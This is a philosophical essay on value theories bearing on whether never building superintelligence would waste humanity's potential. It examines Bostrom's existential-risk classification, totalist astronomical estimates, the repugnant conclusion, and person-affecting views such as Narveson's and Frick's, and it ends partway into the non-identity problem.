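# Value theories on which forgoing superintelligence loses little or nothing

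## The charge that never building superintelligence wastes humanity's potential

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Most debate about it concerns the dangers of building it, but a smaller debate concerns never building it. Some philosophers hold that forgoing superintelligence would be a disaster comparable to human extinction, because humanity would lose most of the value it could ever create. We will call this the curtailed-potential charge. It applies even to a future in which humanity survives for a very long time and people live well.

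The charge belongs to axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Such a ranking does not settle what anyone ought to do. A person could think that a future with superintelligence would be better and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about. But the charge depends on a ranking that proponents of several moral views reject. Some hold that people who never come into existence lose nothing. Others put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, or think that human-scale lives and a human-scale history are valuable enough.

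### Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or permanently and drastically destroy its "potential for desirable future development". When such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so distant descendants count even if they are no longer *Homo sapiens*.

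He sorts the catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes and rework human biology. It could also build computers powerful enough to run emulations of human brains, or wholly artificial superintelligent minds.

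| Class | What happens | Subclasses | Does the definition need a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | None | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation | Yes |
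| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good | None | Yes |

Forgoing superintelligence falls under what Bostrom calls plateauing, a form of permanent stagnation in which progress levels off perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. His example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be narrower, since medicine or energy technology could keep improving. But he also writes that a mature civilisation would either be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so on his account humanity without superintelligence never reaches maturity, whatever else it invents.

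In the table's last column, Bostrom gives "purely descriptive criteria" for extinction and stagnation, whereas flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a view of what a good future would contain. Whether humanity has stagnated depends only on how its technology compares with what is feasible, not on whether people are happy or their institutions just. Humanity could live in peace on Earth for all of the billion years or so that the planet may remain habitable. If it never came near the technological ceiling, it would count as stagnant all that time, and as prematurely extinct when it died out.

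He is just as clear that an existential catastrophe, as he defines it, need not be bad all things considered, though he expects that most would be. One possible exception is a catastrophe that prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. A permanent plateau is an existential catastrophe by definition, but anyone who wants to condemn it still has to add a premise about value. Readers may think the definition settles the moral question because "catastrophe" ordinarily implies that something is bad.

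However, Bostrom partly mixes description with evaluation. His general definition contains the word "desirable", and he places all existential risks in a region of "crushing" severity, which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. A comfortable plateau kills nobody, and it reduces the quality of life only if the baseline is the life people might have had with mature technology rather than the life they have today. Since Bostrom says that stagnation would be crushing, he seems to have the higher baseline in mind. The choice of baseline makes little difference for a collapse into permanent poverty, but it determines whether a plateau counts as crushing.

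In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks differently, as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In the second chapter, he gives extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as the ways this could happen. His definition does not mention technological maturity, and whether a pleasant plateau belongs on the list depends on how broadly one defines "dystopia".

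This difference has already come up in a dispute over longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, complained that Bostrom builds a commitment to space settlement and the technological enhancement of human beings into the concept of existential risk. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* replies that Ord's definition has no such commitment, and that Ord pairs it with a "Long Reflection" in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential. Torres has a point about Bostrom's classification, but Bostrom's own disclaimer weakens it, because a person can accept the classification and still think a given plateau harmless. Ord's definition raises the value question earlier, because one has to say what humanity's potential is before one can say that a plateau destroys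 it.

### Who makes the charge

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom called the permanent loss of the chance to reach technological maturity "a prima facie enormous loss". He argued that mature technology would give a civilisation access to far more matter and energy, through space settlement, and let it turn those resources into value more efficiently. The outcome could be "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". He also suggested that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. He hedged these claims ("prima facie", "plausibly"), and they concern mature technology in general, with superintelligent minds only one of the things it would make possible.

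Ten years later, Bostrom referred to superintelligence specifically. He told the online magazine UnHerd in November 2023 that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", and that all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through superintelligence. He had started to worry that public alarm might overshoot and lead to something like a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and he still wanted somewhat more concern about AI than there was at the time. He also described existential catastrophe more loosely than in 2013, as extinction or a permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state. That state had to be sufficiently bad to qualify, so calling a plateau a catastrophe by this standard requires first showing that it is bad enough.

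The interview mixes this charge with a separate complaint that humanity might go extinct from another cause if it never builds superintelligence. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. Bostrom thinks that if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it would handle the other two. This argument is about survival, so even someone who doesn't care about astronomical numbers of future lives can accept it. The charge of wasted potential has to hold even if humanity survives without superintelligence, so extinction risks such as an engineered plague can't support it.

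The charge also does not rest on what living people would lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares forgoing superintelligence with developing it. The main loss from forgoing it in that comparison is that people now alive continue to die of disease and old age. He deliberately leaves possible future generations out of the comparison.

Ord comes close to making the charge in his opening chapter. He writes that technology is "essential for humanity to achieve its longterm potential", because without it the accumulated risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would doom humanity, and people would never reach the highest flourishing they are capable of. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that the benefits of technology overall have far exceeded its everyday risks. These remarks concern technology in general. When he turns to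 AI in the same chapter, he warns that people must learn to align the goals of machines with human interests before the machines become more powerful than people.

It is hard to say how many people hold this view. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the 2023 interview, reports that a common opinion in the writer's circle of people concerned about existential risk is that it would be tragic never to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a human's). This is one person's impression of some acquaintances, but it fits Bostrom, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years and still wants humanity to build superintelligence.

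### Why a pause is a different matter

Bostrom's 2026 paper opens by noting that some people have called for "a pause or permanent halt to AI development". Only the permanent halt would forgo superintelligence. A pause only delays fulfilling humanity's potential, and on the impersonal accounting behind the charge, delay loses very little. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that putting humanity on a good track matters far more than getting there soon, and that even several million years would be a "brief" delay in this context. Someone who accepts the whole charge can therefore consistently support a pause of ten or a hundred years. For many settings of the model in his 2026 paper, Bostrom himself favours rapid progress to AGI followed by a short pause before full deployment.

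It is harder to tell whether the charge applies to bans with no end date. The AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reads them as proposing a treaty of unlimited duration, but he thinks they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what is presumably a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the planet through the transition. If Bostrom has read them correctly, the charge does not apply to their aim. Other writers want an indefinite moratorium because they find even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation intolerable, and that reason would no longer hold if the chance fell far enough.

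A ban could outlast the intentions behind it. Bostrom feared this in the UnHerd interview, where he used the image of a "permafrost", and he doubted that a civilisation which resolved to wait a thousand years would stay on track for that long. But this is a forecast about politics. It gives advocates of a pause a reason to design it well, but it does not make a pause the same as a decision never to build.

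### The charge in three premises

Stated in full, the charge runs as follows.

1. Humanity cannot realise most of its potential without superintelligence.
2. The choice to forgo superintelligence is permanent.
3. The potential that humanity leaves unrealised is a great loss.

If all three are true, forgoing superintelligence is a great loss even when humanity survives and lives well. Calling it an "existential catastrophe" then condemns it, which Bostrom's classification alone did not do.

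Humanity may not need superintelligence to achieve most of its potential. Ord knows of no fundamental obstacle to reaching other stars. He thinks the main impediment is the time it takes to learn how, but he notes that only sixty-eight years passed between the first aeroplane flight and the launch of a spacecraft bound for the stars, and that a billion years is "a long education". If humans could spread through the galaxy without superintelligence, much of what Bostrom has in view might survive a ban on it, although the part that consists of artificial minds would probably be much smaller.

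The choice may also not be permanent, partly by Bostrom's own reasoning. He argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to remain on a plateau. Eventually it either advances to maturity or declines towards collapse and perhaps extinction. Something like the global regime in his example would have to keep humanity on the plateau for ages, and no generation can bind its successors for a million years merely by making a decision.

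Either doubt might answer the charge without any help from moral philosophy. If both premises are granted for the sake of argument, superintelligence is the only way to realise most of humanity's potential, and humanity gives it up for good. The remaining question is whether the unrealised potential is a great loss. A loss normally falls on someone, but on a comfortable plateau the people who exist may be quite content, and the vast populations that might have existed are not there to miss anything.

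Bostrom avoids this difficulty by assuming that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life has the same value whether it already exists or has yet to begin. He presents this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and does not try to prove that class correct. He thinks other outlooks also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophes, but allows that the degree of badness "may vary substantially among different moral theories".

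## How the total view arrives at an astronomical loss

Bostrom's simplified theory is a version of the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare, whoever has it. If a happy life never begins, the world is worse because it contains less welfare than it might have, even though nobody exists who misses out. So the loss from staying on a comfortable plateau does not have to fall on anyone, and its size depends on how many good lives the universe could hold.

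The total view underlies totalist longtermism, the position that our actions matter mostly through their effect on the total value of the far future. The case for this position depends on a few very large numbers.

### The estimates

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom assumed that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars and that advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. A more cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans and assumes ten billion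 around each star, still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

In 2013 Bostrom estimated how many lives the whole future could hold, instead of the rate of loss. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Biological humans spread across the reachable universe could live 10³⁴ years in total, or about 10³² lives. If most minds run on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵² lives of normal length. He offers these as lower bounds. In a note he concedes that some inputs are debatable, such as one habitable planet for every thousand stars, but he thinks errors of a few orders of magnitude hardly matter.

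Greaves and MacAskill's estimates in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) range from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The table compares some of these futures with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth.

| Future | Estimate by | Lives | 10¹⁶ lives on Earth as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans across the Solar System | Greaves and MacAskill | 10²⁷ | 1 in 10¹¹ |
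| Biological humans across the reachable universe | Bostrom | 10³² | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans across the Milky Way | Greaves and MacAskill | 10³⁶ | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Digital minds across the Milky Way | Greaves and MacAskill | 10⁴⁵ | 1 in 10²⁹ |
| Digital minds across the reachable universe | Bostrom | 10⁵² | 1 in 10³⁶ |

These estimates are rough. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for biological humans in one galaxy is larger than Bostrom's for the whole reachable universe, because theirs assumes denser settlement that lasts much longer. But calling the largest figures unlikely does little to weaken the argument. The expected number of lives is the average over all scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario a person gives any credence tends to dominate it. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way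 adds 10³² lives on its own.

### What a billion good years on Earth are worth

Suppose that humanity forgoes superintelligence and lives well on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ good lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. It is also about one part in 10³⁶ of Bostrom's largest figure. On the total view, this future is still far better than everyone dying tomorrow, but as proportions of Bostrom's figure the two are almost indistinguishable. At his 2003 rate, everything good in those billion years is worth about as much as settling the supercluster a ten-trillionth of a second sooner.

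Even if each life on Earth were a million times as good as a life elsewhere, Earth's share of the total would rise only to one part in 10³⁰. Bostrom's 10³² biological humans in space make up only one part in 10²⁰ of the total, so nearly all of the loss consists of minds on computers. In his calculation, these minds are emulations of ordinary human brains and would not be superintelligent. Forgoing superintelligence therefore loses the full sum only if humanity could not build such minds, or spread them through space, without superintelligent help.

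Suppose humanity has to choose between a guaranteed billion good years on Earth and a gamble on superintelligence that ends either in 10⁵² good lives or in extinction. Given this proportion, someone who accepts the total view and maximises expected value should gamble if the chance of success is better than one in 10³⁶. But the gamble looks attractive only when the alternative is never to build. If humanity could wait until the odds improve, waiting would be better than gambling now. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion years is ten million.

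The intuition behind these sums owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a passage from 1984 that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. With today's population and Bostrom's figure for the Earth, the first war kills about eight billion people. The second kills another eighty million and prevents some 10¹⁶ future lives.

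Parfit's argument, which many readers find persuasive, supports the curtailed-potential charge less than it seems to. It depends on the value of a long history on Earth, which humanity can still have if it forgoes superintelligence. The charge requires a fourth outcome, in which peace leads to 10⁵² lives across the universe. On the total view, the gap between that outcome and a billion years of peace on Earth is about 10³⁶ times the gap between those years of peace and extinction. A person can agree with Parfit about the two wars without having the intuition that the fourth outcome is so much better than peace on Earth.

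Bostrom turns his estimates into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent plateau as well as extinction, so neither counts as an OK outcome. He says the rule is not absolutely valid, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

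### The premises and how far they can bend

Bostrom's sums rest on five premises.

1. The value of lives adds up.
2. A life that people could create counts as much as a life already under way.
3. It makes no difference when a life takes place.
4. Advanced technology can turn the resources of space into valuable lives.
5. Those lives would be good on balance.

Bostrom says that several of these assumptions can be relaxed. The value of a world need not be a perfect sum of the value of the lives in it. For example, diversity may be part of what makes a world good, and extra people may add less and less of it, but his conclusion still holds if some other significant part of the good keeps adding up. He also allows value to include meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, not just pleasure or satisfied desires. Turning resources into value does not require minds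 on computers either, as his estimates for biological humans show.

He also thinks the argument can accommodate "some degree" of discounting, which means giving future goods less weight than present ones. It can't accommodate much, because a constant rate of 1% a year leaves a good ten thousand years away with about two parts in 10⁴⁴ of its value. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to need billions of years to reach even 1% of its maximum resources. However, many philosophers see no reason to care less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley make this one of their premises in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*.

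Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption. People commonly think that even current lives are worthwhile, and he thinks a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably secure at least the minimum conditions for a life worth living. If those lives would instead be bad, multiplying by their number gives an astronomical harm.

The argument is much harder to sustain without the premise about created lives. When Bostrom drops it in the 2003 paper, the main loss from sudden extinction becomes an average of forty years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He compares this to other great disasters such as poverty and disease, and says that preventing it would be very important but would not completely dominate everything else. The loss becomes astronomical again only if some of those people might live long enough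 to share in the settlement of space.

Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, say their argument does not require the total view. But their thesis is that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Someone could accept this and devote all their effort to protecting a long future on Earth, so the thesis does not imply that such a future is nearly as bad as extinction.

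### The repugnant conclusion

The total view implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, which he found unacceptable. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) gives a version in which, for any population whose members all have the same very high welfare, there is a better population whose members all have very low positive welfare. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a total of one trillion units. A hundred trillion people with 0.02 units each have a total of two trillion, so the second world is better on the total view.

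The same reasoning applies to the choice about superintelligence. A universe of 10⁵² people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than an Earth with 10¹⁶ wonderful lives, as long as its average welfare was more than one part in 10³⁶ of Earth's. The total view also implies a "very repugnant" conclusion that Arrhenius describes. A world can be better than one of excellent lives, no matter how many of its people suffer or how badly, if it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

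Bostrom has extremely long and fulfilling lives in mind, not drab ones, and someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion may still think that losing them would be a great pity. But the objection concerns the rule for adding up welfare. If that rule gives absurd results in some cases, it is a poor reason to believe that a flourishing Earth realises almost nothing of what matters.

Totalists can reply that every rival theory has a serious problem too. Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of five conditions, each of which looks hard to deny. In informal terms:

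- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Non-extreme priority:** A slight gain for one person does not outweigh raising a large enough number of people from very low to very high welfare.
- **Non-elitism:** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is no worse overall if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
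- **Weak non-sadism:** There is some number of miserable lives such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those miserable lives.
- **Weak quality addition:** Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The total view violates the condition of weak quality addition. Anyone who keeps that condition has to give up one of the other four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, philosophers who try to escape the repugnant conclusion have found it unexpectedly hard to do so without accepting some other result that is just as counterintuitive. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) sets out common ground among twenty-nine researchers, including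 Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary*, an online post about the paper, reports that some of them think the conclusion is true, while others think it wouldn't be a great problem if it were true, or that it makes no sense. But they agree that it should not receive undue attention in population ethics.

Philosophers also dispute how much the theorems prove. The theorems assume that a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021) acknowledges that someone who denies this can satisfy all the conditions with a lexical view, on which no amount of a lesser good outweighs a higher one. But it argues that the theorems can be rebuilt without the assumption for choices between risky prospects. Thomas's *Some possibilities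 in population axiology* (2018) finds further weaknesses, including a supposedly egalitarian condition in some of the theorems.

This dispute matters less to the curtailed-potential charge than one might expect. The theorems show that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject the total view, but they give no reason to accept it. And a lexical view that ranks excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones could still count the absence of 10⁵² excellent lives as an enormous loss. To make the loss small, a theory has to change how additional good lives count, as views do that average welfare or count only lives above some threshold.

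### Whether the future would last long enough

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the total view for the sake of argument and asks whether humanity is likely to survive long enough to reach such numbers. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, so even eliminating that risk entirely would add only one century's worth of value.

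More optimistic models allow each century to be better than the one before. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. Cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times that value. The stakes are therefore astronomical when the risk is low, but many people who stress those stakes think the risk is high.

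Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but his reasoning also bears on how much we would lose by forgoing superintelligence. A risk of 0.1% per century leaves humanity with less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for a million years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to cut the risk to about one in fourteen million per century. Continuing risk lowers the expected value of a quiet life on Earth as well as that of a civilisation spread across galaxies.

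Totalists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then falls to a very low level. In Thorstad's model, if the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for fifty centuries, the same action is worth only a tenth of one century. He considers three reasons to expect an early drop and finds all of them weak:

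- Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained in detail how this would reduce the risk enough.
- Richer societies might spend more on safety. The economic model behind this idea treats consumption as the source of danger, though most of the risk seems to come from new technology.
- Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids. It would do much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

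In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is the most important possibility for a decision about superintelligence, but it supports Bostrom's separate argument about survival rather than the charge of wasted potential.

Totalists can also appeal to uncertainty. For someone who gives even a 1% chance to a nearly risk-free future with 10⁵² lives, the expected number of lives is still at least 10⁵⁰. To resist this, a critic has to be almost certain that risk will never fall that low, or deny that we should base decisions on tiny chances of enormous value. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

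### Futures that differ by degree

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, challenges the division of futures into catastrophes and successes. It argues that maxipok makes sense only if almost every likely future has either close to no value or some very high value, and if nothing we do can produce a result in between. The paper gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would make every later period 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, maxipok recommends accepting the government, for a value of 95, even though refusing it has an expected value of 99.

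Different groups might also divide the resources of space, some using them well and others badly. The result could then fall anywhere between worthless and ideal, and moderate improvements could matter as much as preventing catastrophe. Bostrom himself has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in how good they are.

This makes it less informative to group a comfortable plateau with extinction, but it barely reduces the totalist's estimate of the loss. Suppose a civilisation with superintelligence used only a millionth of its resources well and the rest to no effect. It would still have 10⁴⁶ good lives, 10³⁰ times as many as the Earth over a billion years.

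A plateau compares much more favorably if there is an upper limit to how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, on Earth or beyond, with free choice among many cultures, little suffering, and continued scientific and technological progress. By its authors' intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On an unlimited total view, the gamble is worth taking whenever the better future is more than a thousand times as good as the utopia. The utopia is more ambitious than a plateau, but nothing in its description clearly requires superintelligence.

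Even so, the paper does not endorse an upper limit. With such a limit, the value of what we do now could depend on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens were, which seems irrelevant. If the universe already contains a great deal of value, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over small differences a limited scale behaves almost like an unlimited one. The paper also finds it implausible that there is a limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If the value of good futures is limited to about that of the common-sense utopia and bad futures have no limit, humanity's survival is bad in expectation when the chance that someone fills all of those systems with suffering is more than about one in 10²².

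## Views on which unborn people lose nothing

Bostrom's estimates give every possible future life the same weight as an existing one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If humanity stays on Earth, the 10⁵² people who might have lived across the universe never exist, so their absence is not worse for anyone.

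### Making people happy and making happy people

*Utilitarianism and New Generations*, by the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967), responds to a common objection that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, as long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This principle does not require creating more people.

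Narveson illustrates the point with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise. The reason is that a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average goes up, but no existing Fervian becomes happier. He thinks the birth of a happy child raises the general happiness only in this empty sense. Being born doesn't make the child happier either, because there is no earlier or alternative state of the child to compare.

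Another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, had said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of one million equally happy beings. Narveson called this a matter of taste. He thought that all moral reasons concern people who would gain or lose by what we do, and that we have no duty to create more people in order to have more duties. After all, we ought to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we should make as many as possible. He would presumably also have called a preference for 10⁵² lives over 10¹⁶ a matter of taste.

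Narveson treated misery differently, arguing that people break a duty to prevent suffering only if someone suffers whom they could have spared. A couple who stay childless have not failed to make their child happy, since there is no such child. But if a couple knowingly have a child with a painful lifelong disease, that child suffers, and they could have prevented it. Jonathan Bennett's *On maximizing happiness* (1978) similarly explained the wrong as misery for an actual person, not a threat of misery to a possible one.

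The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is reason not to create miserable lives, but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. In a 1973 paper, Narveson wrote that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), who quotes the sentence, calls this neutrality our most common intuition and says he shares it. According to Johann Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), Broome still felt its pull in a 2012 book, after almost fifteen years of arguing against it.

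Two of Broome's examples show how strongly people hold the intuition. In one, a couple could have a child with a good life but expect to be happier without children. Broome says we think they have no positive reason to have the child, rather than a reason that their own interests outweigh. In the other, a safer road would save lives. Each person saved may have many descendants, whose combined welfare would usually be much greater than that person's own, but nobody counts these descendants when deciding what the road is worth.

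### Whose welfare counts

Person-affecting views differ over whose welfare gives us moral reasons. Suppose humanity must either build or forgo superintelligence, and any welfare level above zero means a life worth living. Ana is alive today. Bo has not been born yet but will exist either way. Ten billion other people will exist only if humanity builds it.

| | Welfare if humanity forgoes | Welfare if humanity builds |
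|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 72 |
| Bo | 80 | 75 |
| Each of ten billion others | Never exists | 90 |

On the total view, building is better by about 900 billion units. The main person-affecting views give other answers:

- **Presentism:** Only people alive now count, so Ana's two extra units make building slightly better. Bo's loss does not matter.
- **Necessitarianism:** Only people who will exist whatever we do count. Ana and Bo have 150 units between them if humanity forgoes and 147 if it builds, so forgoing is slightly better.
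- **Actualism:** Everyone who ever exists counts, given what humanity actually does. If humanity forgoes, only Ana and Bo count and forgoing was right. If humanity builds, the ten billion others count as well. Their lives are good for them, so building was right.

Presentists and necessitarians give ten billion excellent lives less weight than a few units of welfare for Ana or Bo. Actualists can't say which choice is right until humanity has made it. Frick objects that the rightness of an act should not depend on whether anyone performs it. If rightness does depend on that, people have to know what they will do before they can work out what they ought to do.

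*The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a similar circle. A woman considers conceiving a child who would be miserable. While the child is merely possible, its interests don't count, so she may conceive. Once she decides to conceive, the child becomes a future person whose interests count, so she should not. If she changes her mind, the child is merely possible again, and the reasoning starts over.

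A different problem for presentism is that a presentist would still favour building for the sake of Ana's two units even if the ten billion others each had a life at minus 90. Frick discusses a repair called "asymmetrical necessitarianism", which the philosopher Ben Bradley has described without endorsing. On this view, everyone's misery counts, but happiness counts only if it goes to people who will exist in any case. This captures both halves of the procreation asymmetry but doesn't explain why an extra person's misery should matter so much when their happiness would not matter at all.

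### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick tries to provide the missing explanation. Totalists treat welfare as something to promote, so they value extra welfare equally whether it goes to an existing person or a new one. Frick thinks they have the explanation backwards. In his view, welfare matters because people matter, and people do not matter as containers for welfare. His argument has four steps.

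1. Someone's lack of happiness is a moral concern only if that person matters.
2. A person matters because of their moral status, which depends on properties such as having interests and being able to choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties, and so has no moral status.
4. It is therefore of no moral concern that a person who never exists lacks happiness, and we have no reason to create anyone merely to secure it.

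This argument might seem to imply that we have no reason to avoid creating a miserable person either, because that person also has no moral status if they never exist. Frick replies that when we create someone, we bring into force a standard that the person's life should be at least worth living. We have reason to avoid situations where a standard applies and we can't meet it, but no reason to bring a standard into force just so that we can meet it. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but owning one is not a reason to climb it.

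Frick thinks we have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, their life is worth living. We can comply either by giving the person a good life or by creating nobody. More specific reasons follow from this one by two rules. If a person already exists, we have reason to make their life worth living. If we could not make a person's life worth living, we have reason not to create them. Neither rule gives us a reason to create someone because their life would be good.

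Frick later published the argument as an article, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider his account more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) argues that Frick's analogies with other kinds of reasons fail, and denies that his conclusion follows from the idea that we should help people for their own sake. An online post, *Against Conditional Beneficence*, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people.

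Frick does not claim that his argument against totalists is conclusive. Someone can agree that welfare matters because people matter and still think we have a reason to give people the benefit of existing. But if Frick is right, totalists are mistaken about even a single extra life, because the fact that it would be happy gives us no reason to create it, and the same is true of 10⁵² more.

### From extinction to forgoing

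Torres, a critic of longtermism, sorts views about human extinction by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early. So if everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is bad as well. For totalists, the loss is the happy lives that nobody will live, while others regret unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe.

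Torres drew this distinction for extinction, but we can extend it to forgoing superintelligence. On an equivalence view, forgoing it is bad only to the extent that it is bad for the people who live with the decision. Some may die of diseases that better technology would have cured, and a ban might require intrusive policing. On a further-loss view, the empty galaxies are an additional loss, and the curtailed-potential charge depends on counting that loss. Unlike extinction, forgoing superintelligence could leave people living without it for a billion years, so an equivalence theorist still has to ask how those people fare.

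The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches an equivalence view through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that if a principle permitting extinction does not harm current people's interests against their will, nobody can reasonably reject it, so the extinction is not wrong. The same reasoning should apply to a principle that permits humanity to forgo superintelligence. People who never exist cannot reject that principle, though a patient who hopes superintelligence will lead to a cure might reasonably do so.

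This shows at most that forgoing superintelligence would wrong no one, but the charge is about which outcome is better. Parfit (2017) points out in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that Scanlon did not think his theory covered all of morality.

### The non-identity problem

Suppose that humanity forgoes superintelligence, and that people three centuries from now live to about eighty. With superintelligence, the same number of people would have lived for several hundred healthy years. The choice to forgo superintelligence does not make the people who live to eighty worse off, because they would never have existed if their ancestors had chosen differently. Who comes into existence depends on exactly when each child is conceived. A decision that alters daily life everywhere soon leads to different couples and different children, and eventually to a completely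 different population.

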